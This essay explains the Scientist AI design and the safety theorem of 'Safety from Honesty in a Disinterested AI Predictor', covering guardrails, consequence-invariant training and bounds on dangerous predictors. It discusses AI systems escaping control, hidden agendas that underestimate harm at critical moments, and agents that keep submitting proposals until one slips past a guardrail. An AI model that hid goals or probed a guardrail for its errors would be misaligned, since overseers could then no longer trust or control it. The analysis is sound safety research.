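That neutrality also makes the missing-loop view the better guide to misuse. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that what a planner learns about how its environment works helps with every task in it, whereas an imitator learns from a demonstration only about the task demonstrated. The planner still needs a way to recognise success at a new task, but a photograph or a written instruction can be enough. Once somebody has built an accurate causal model, using it to pursue a new goal takes little extra work, even if its developers would have refused to pursue that goal.

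Separation by component is useful against accidents because, if the search is in ordinary code, its owner can read the goal, limit the options it considers and switch it off. Separation by disposition matters when no person is directing the system. Neither kind of separation stops a user who can ask the model as many questions as they like.

A provider that runs the model on its own computers could limit how many questions users can ask, or look for users who send 1,024 nearly identical ones. These measures would stop a crude loop that keeps querying the model. They would do less against a skilled searcher, since the robot planner often succeeded after a single prediction and a correction, and they would do nothing once the model's weights were public.

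## The Scientist AI design and its safety argument

If a causal model becomes dangerous mainly when somebody adds a goal and a search, developers could try to build a very knowledgeable model without either. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain the world and forecast the effects of different actions without preferring any outcome over another. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* turns the proposal into formal requirements and proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous system.

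### Intelligence without a goal

Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a combination of three things, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. *Intelligence* is its knowledge and ability to reason with that knowledge. *Goal-directedness* is a preference for some outcomes over others. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, may have plenty of intelligence and many goals but has no affordances.

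The safety argument for Scientist AI is that, to escape human control, an AI system needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals, so removing any one of them would remove most of the danger. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, including causal knowledge. Its only action is to report a probability, and its training should give it no goals.

The Scientist AI design uses a broad definition of a goal. A classifier trained to match observed frequencies has no goal in this sense, but one that gives double weight to one class does. By this standard, a cancer screening program that penalises missed tumours more heavily than false alarms is slightly goal-directed. A hospital needs that preference somewhere, and this design would put it in the ordinary code that uses the forecast.

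A language model trained only to predict text has no goal under this definition, but a prompt can lead it to imitate people who have goals. Bengio and colleagues therefore don't want Scientist AI to learn by imitating text.

### Averaging over causal theories

The 2025 design has two learned parts. A world model generates causal theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. In the 2026 version, a network called the Predictor gives the probability that a statement is true, and a second network called the Explainer suggests unobserved facts that might be relevant.

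In both versions, the correct answer is the *Bayesian posterior*, which weights each theory by its simplicity and by how well it predicts the data:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory).

The system averages the theories' answers, weighting each by the theory's posterior probability. Suppose it has only the phone company's records, which fit two theories equally well. If faults cause calls, making everyone ring the helpline would leave departures at 14%. If calls cause faults, departures would rise to 35%. With equal weights, the forecast is 24.5%. An ordinary network might converge on one theory and output 14% with high confidence. Averaging is safer for questions about harm because a plausible theory that predicts disaster still raises the forecast probability of harm.

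However, the honest forecast of 24.5% is wrong at both companies. Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns systems that make nearly optimal decisions wherever they are used, and honest uncertainty isn't enough for that. To resolve the uncertainty, someone has to run an experiment, such as making 100 randomly chosen customers ring. Bengio and colleagues would train a program to propose experiments based on how much they should reduce uncertainty about the theories, and people would decide whether to run them.

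The 2026 design also assumes that every future event works through a causal mechanism that already operated in the past. This would let the Predictor cope with a new fault-reporting app, since only the mechanism behind calls has changed. The Predictor could forecast the effect of a rival's buyout offer only if it had learned how people respond to similar offers elsewhere.

Bengio and colleagues also intend the preference for short theories to guard against a theory that might explain the data but contain a hidden agenda. They argue that an agenda takes extra bits to write down, and that ten extra bits reduce a theory's prior weight by a factor of 1,024.

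The same arithmetic can count against a true explanation. The pneumonia records didn't show which patients had received intensive care, so the theory that this care protected people with asthma needs an extra, unrecorded variable. Suppose this theory takes ten more bits than the theory that asthma itself is protective, and that both fit the records equally well. If 15% of patients with asthma would die at home under the intensive-care theory and 5% under the other, the averaged forecast is 5.01%, which is almost as wrong as the original models' predictions. Medical texts that describe asthma as a risk factor could correct this, so the design depends heavily on broad data.

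### Separating claims from facts

Most text records what somebody said, which may be false. The 2026 design therefore requires *contextualisation*, which rewrites every item of training data as either a factual observation or a *communication act*. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven result. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time and place.

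Suppose a manager writes in a trade magazine that closing the helpline reduced departures. The process would work as follows:

1. The training data record that the manager made this claim, with the date and the magazine.
2. The Explainer has to include the statement "closing the helpline reduced departures" among the possible reasons why the manager made the claim. It can add others, such as that the manager misread a correlation.
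3. The Predictor estimates the probability of each, and training adjusts the estimates until they fit together and explain the records.
4. A user can later ask about the statement itself, instead of asking what a manager would say about it.

Scientist AI's designers expect the Predictor to learn about the world this way because one fact can explain many claims. If a drug works, that explains why researchers in several countries say it does. But a shared mistake can also explain many claims. If most managers see that callers leave more often, they may all draw the same wrong conclusion, and the Predictor would have to infer that their agreement adds little evidence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* treats the expectation as a premise that developers still need to test.

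The paper specifies what contextualisation must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. The boundary between factual statements and claims also seems unsettled. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from the organisation where Bengio and several of his co-authors work, gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. But the paper records published scientific theories as claims, so that the Predictor can weigh competing theories against direct observations.

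Whether a statement is labelled a claim or an observation matters because the Predictor can treat a claim as possibly false but must treat an observation as true. If an automatic process wrongly labelled causal claims as observations, those errors would become fixed beliefs. A very cautious process might leave the data with few direct facts about illness, and even fewer about what people want or feel, which nobody can observe directly. A sepsis diagnosis, for example, depends on which definition a hospital uses, so it might have to count as a doctor's claim.

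Contextualisation also means developers can't start from an existing language model, because it has already learned to imitate people. The designers would accept fine-tuning experiments on such a model as evidence about the approach, but the full design requires training a new one.

### Training that ignores consequences

Krueger and colleagues' two-number predictors learned to control their surroundings because an outside process copied whichever ones scored best. The Scientist AI design rules out this kind of selection by requiring *consequence-invariant* training, which must depend only on a fixed set of data and must not reward any version of the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The same rule applies to choosing which saved version to release.

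The Predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. It treats publishing an answer as an intervention and estimates P(y | x, do(answer = q)), the probability of y given x if the system publishes the answer q. Like any intervention, publishing an answer can change the Predictor's forecasts of the future but not its beliefs about the past.

The formal version of the requirement uses symmetry. Let σ be any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss. If J(Q) is the training error of a predictor Q, and σQ is the same predictor after the relabelling, the training error has to satisfy

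J(Q) = J(σQ).

Each training step must also treat Q and σQ alike. A training method that rewarded a predictor for bringing about heads would violate this requirement, because swapping the labels would change the reward.

The paper illustrates the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. The chance of a step to the right equals the chance the predictor publishes, as long as this is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so accuracy alone wouldn't stop a predictor from steering the marker. Suppose the predictor also treats left and right symmetrically. If it forecasts a 70% chance of moving right at position 3, it must forecast a 30% chance of moving right at position −3. It therefore can't push the marker towards position 5 from everywhere on the line. It could still push the marker towards zero from both sides, because zero is its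 own mirror image.

The protection in this example can be limited because it depends on the symmetries of the situation, and the paper doesn't analyse how many symmetries real situations have. The requirement also applies only to training, and a partly trained Predictor may break the symmetry through ordinary errors.

The rule would be hard for a company to follow over several product generations. It allows results from one version's use to enter the next version's training data as ordinary observations. But if the company drops versions that customers dislike and builds on those that sell, it is selecting predictors by their consequences, even if each training run follows the rule. To avoid this, the company would have to keep sales figures out of these decisions, and no property of the network can ensure that it does.

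### The guardrail and the choice of what to publish

The scaffold around the Predictor decides whether to release its answer. It uses the Predictor as a *guardrail*, by asking it how likely a harmful event H is if the system publishes the answer q and if it publishes nothing. The scaffold then calculates

logit P(H | do(publish q)) − logit P(H | do(publish nothing)),

where logit p is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), and a negative result counts as zero. If the result reaches a threshold α, the user gets no prediction.

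In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm. If the chance of harm is 1% when the system gives no answer, releasing the number multiplies the odds of harm by about 42 and raises the log-odds by 3.7. The scaffold would refuse to answer under any sensible threshold.

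Measuring risk in log-odds makes the threshold stricter for rare disasters than for common harms. With a threshold of 1, the scaffold would block an answer that raised the risk from 1 to 4 in 100,000, an increase of 1.4 in log-odds, but release one that raised it from 30% to 40%, an increase of 0.4.

The rule also assumes that saying nothing is safe. This is reasonable for a question about toxins but not for a sepsis alarm, where silence can kill a patient. According to the paper, such cases need a separate analysis. Small risks can also add up. If 500 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and these effects accumulated, the risk would grow from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%. The designers must therefore also assume that the total risk from all released answers stays acceptable.

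When publishing a forecast would affect the outcome, the scaffold also looks for an answer that the Predictor would still give after taking publication into account. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if depositors stay calm and a 90% chance if they panic, and that they panic at any published forecast of 20% or more. Forecasts of 2% and 90% would both be correct once published, so the scaffold can't choose between them on accuracy. It has to use an explicit rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

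That rule would sensibly select 2%, but the software would then be choosing between two futures. If only one forecast is consistent with its own effects, the scaffold publishes it, even though publishing it changes the outcome. For the company whose profits followed its published forecast, the scaffold would give the self-fulfilling figure of 10.5 instead of the counterfactual oracle's 6. Bengio and colleagues suggest that users could avoid such effects by asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

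### The bound on dangerous predictors

A perfectly trained Predictor would match the posterior exactly, but the safety theorem concerns the imperfect versions that come earlier in training. A predictor is *dangerous* in the theorem's sense if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with never publishing anything.

The theorem sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training error. Two quantities then matter:

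- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are still random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band.

If ν_t is the distribution of predictors that training could have produced by step t, and A is the set of dangerous ones, then

ν_t(A) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band (C_bad), and training can raise that share at most a thousandfold (R_shell). Within each band, the dangerous share after training is then at most C_bad × R_shell, or one in a million. The overall share is an average over the bands, so it has the same bound. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is therefore at most one in a million at every step of training.

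The theorem therefore holds for any training method with a known C_bad and R_shell, but it is useful only if their product is small. If training could raise the share a billionfold in this example, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing. The safety argument depends on the reasons to think that both quantities are small.

The argument for C_bad is that training never receives a signal about consequences, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident if dangerousness correlated with something training does respond to, such as the size of its adjustments. The paper suggests testing for this by checking whether such features can identify stand-ins for dangerous predictors within a band.

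### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

The argument about R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm occurs only if it approves 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If any given error occurs in 1 in 100 comparable predictors, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10^(−20,000). The paper presents this calculation as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

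Errors in a neural network are often far from independent, because the network applies what it has learned to every similar case. The harm would require 10,000 errors, but a guardrail that had wrongly learned that constant reassurance is harmless might approve all 10,000 replies because of that one mistake, without any hidden goal. If 1 in 100 comparable predictors had made the same mistake, about 1 in 100 would be dangerous.

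The paper's appendix partly allows for this. Its estimate of how rare a harmful pattern is depends on how many separate deviations the pattern needs, and, as the appendix notes, the estimate can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training error. The design also requires training to include enough questions about harm that errors on them raise the training error. But a single mistaken belief about reassurance could affect so few of these questions that the training error would stay low.

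R_shell would be difficult to measure. Developers could generate random networks and check how many are dangerous, but almost none would predict well, so this would reveal little about the low-error bands that matter for a finished product. The paper suggests adapting methods from statistical physics for sampling rare states. It also proposes that testers search narrow bands for dangerous predictors, which could refute the claim that they are rare if many turned up but could not prove it.

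Another worry is that a network's answers might not reflect everything it has learned. It might contain a process that pursues a goal, gives sensible explanations and underestimates harm only at critical moments. The designers reply that the Explainer has to state its reasons in words and that the Predictor checks whether they are consistent. They accept that this only partly solves the problem, since some internal knowledge may never appear in words. For the remaining cases, they argue that underestimating harm so selectively takes coordinated errors, which are rare. This argument relies on the same unmeasured R_shell.

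The paper also gives a simpler result that doesn't depend on the premise about C_bad or on any claim about what training favours. As computing power grows, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so its guarded answers become as safe as the posterior's. The result doesn't apply to any particular finished system, because every such system will have had limited training.

Both results measure danger by what the posterior predicts, not by what actually happens. If nothing in the data suggests that a drug harms pregnant women, a Predictor that approves the drug for them counts as safe. The theorem also does not cover scattered honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or interactions between several Predictors. A guarantee against hidden goals is valuable even with these limits, but it would not have prevented the deaths at the cancer centre, because the forecasts there were honest.

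### What exists so far

The published work is more developed in theory than in engineering. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that existing methods could generate causal theories with roughly the right probabilities, but only in narrow subjects and with theories short enough for networks much smaller than frontier models to generate. They planned to fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail in the short term and to train a full Scientist AI from scratch in the long term.

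The 2026 paper leaves empirical tests to future work, and LawZero also says that the assumptions would benefit from them. The main conditions of the safety argument had the following support:

| Condition | Support in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The training data separate claims from facts | Detailed requirements, but no finished algorithm |
| The Predictor learns whether statements are true, not just what people say | Informal argument, with proposed tests |
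| The posterior's own guarded answers are safe overall | An assumption to check for each use |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every error band | A geometric argument, but no measurements |
| Training doesn't strongly favour them | Partly the ban on rewarding consequences, otherwise an assumption |

Some of these tests could start before anyone builds the whole system. Researchers could ask a small Predictor whether a claim is true and whether a given person would make it, and check that the two answers differ where they should. They could also rephrase or translate the questions and check whether the probabilities stay the same.

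A conditional proof is still useful at this stage because it identifies what developers would have to measure and which training methods would invalidate the argument. For example, it rules out a Predictor trained by reinforcement learning on the results of its own actions. But a regulator can't use the proof to determine how likely a particular system is to be dangerous without good estimates of C_bad and R_shell, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice.

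### Where the agency goes

Scientist AI avoids the original conflict between safety and robustness by relying on the Predictor's lack of goals, rather than its ignorance, for safety. The Predictor is still supposed to model how people respond to pressure and how a plan to seize resources would work. If the design works, customers who want forecasts that hold up when conditions change could get them without buying an agent.

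But many customers want software that acts, and the designers expect to provide this through the scaffold. They argue that tool use, searches and experiments don't require an agentic Predictor, because explicit code can organise them. The scaffold may even call an untrusted agent and use the Predictor to check each action the agent proposes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* states that its guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the Predictor inside an agentic system, and leaves the safety of such systems to later work.

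Keeping the goal in ordinary code makes it easier to inspect and control. But if the scaffold calls an untrusted agent, part of the planning happens in another network, which may be as hard to inspect as today's agents. The guardrail then has to be good enough to catch harmful actions that network proposes.

The theorem relies on harmful patterns of error being unlikely to arise by chance during training. It doesn't address an agent that keeps proposing actions until one passes the guardrail. Such an agent is searching for the guardrail's errors, so a few ordinary ones may be enough to let a harmful action through. Suppose the guardrail catches 99% of harmful proposals. If an agent submitted 100 different harmful proposals and the errors were independent, the probability of at least one passing would be about 63%. This could happen even if the agent didn't understand the guardrail and the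 guardrail had no hidden goal.

Bengio and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that very capable systems might find convoluted ways around safety rules, and say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks. They also suggest rejecting actions that are harmful under any plausible reading of the rules. A scaffold could add simpler protections, such as stopping the agent after a few rejected proposals and alerting a person.

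A guardrail also has to be robust in the demanding sense, because an agent that finds new strategies creates situations unlike those in the training data, and the guardrail has to forecast their effects correctly the first time. Better causal knowledge would help it, but would also help anyone who connected the Predictor to a planning loop without a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this risk and conclude that technical measures can't remove it without laws and international agreements.
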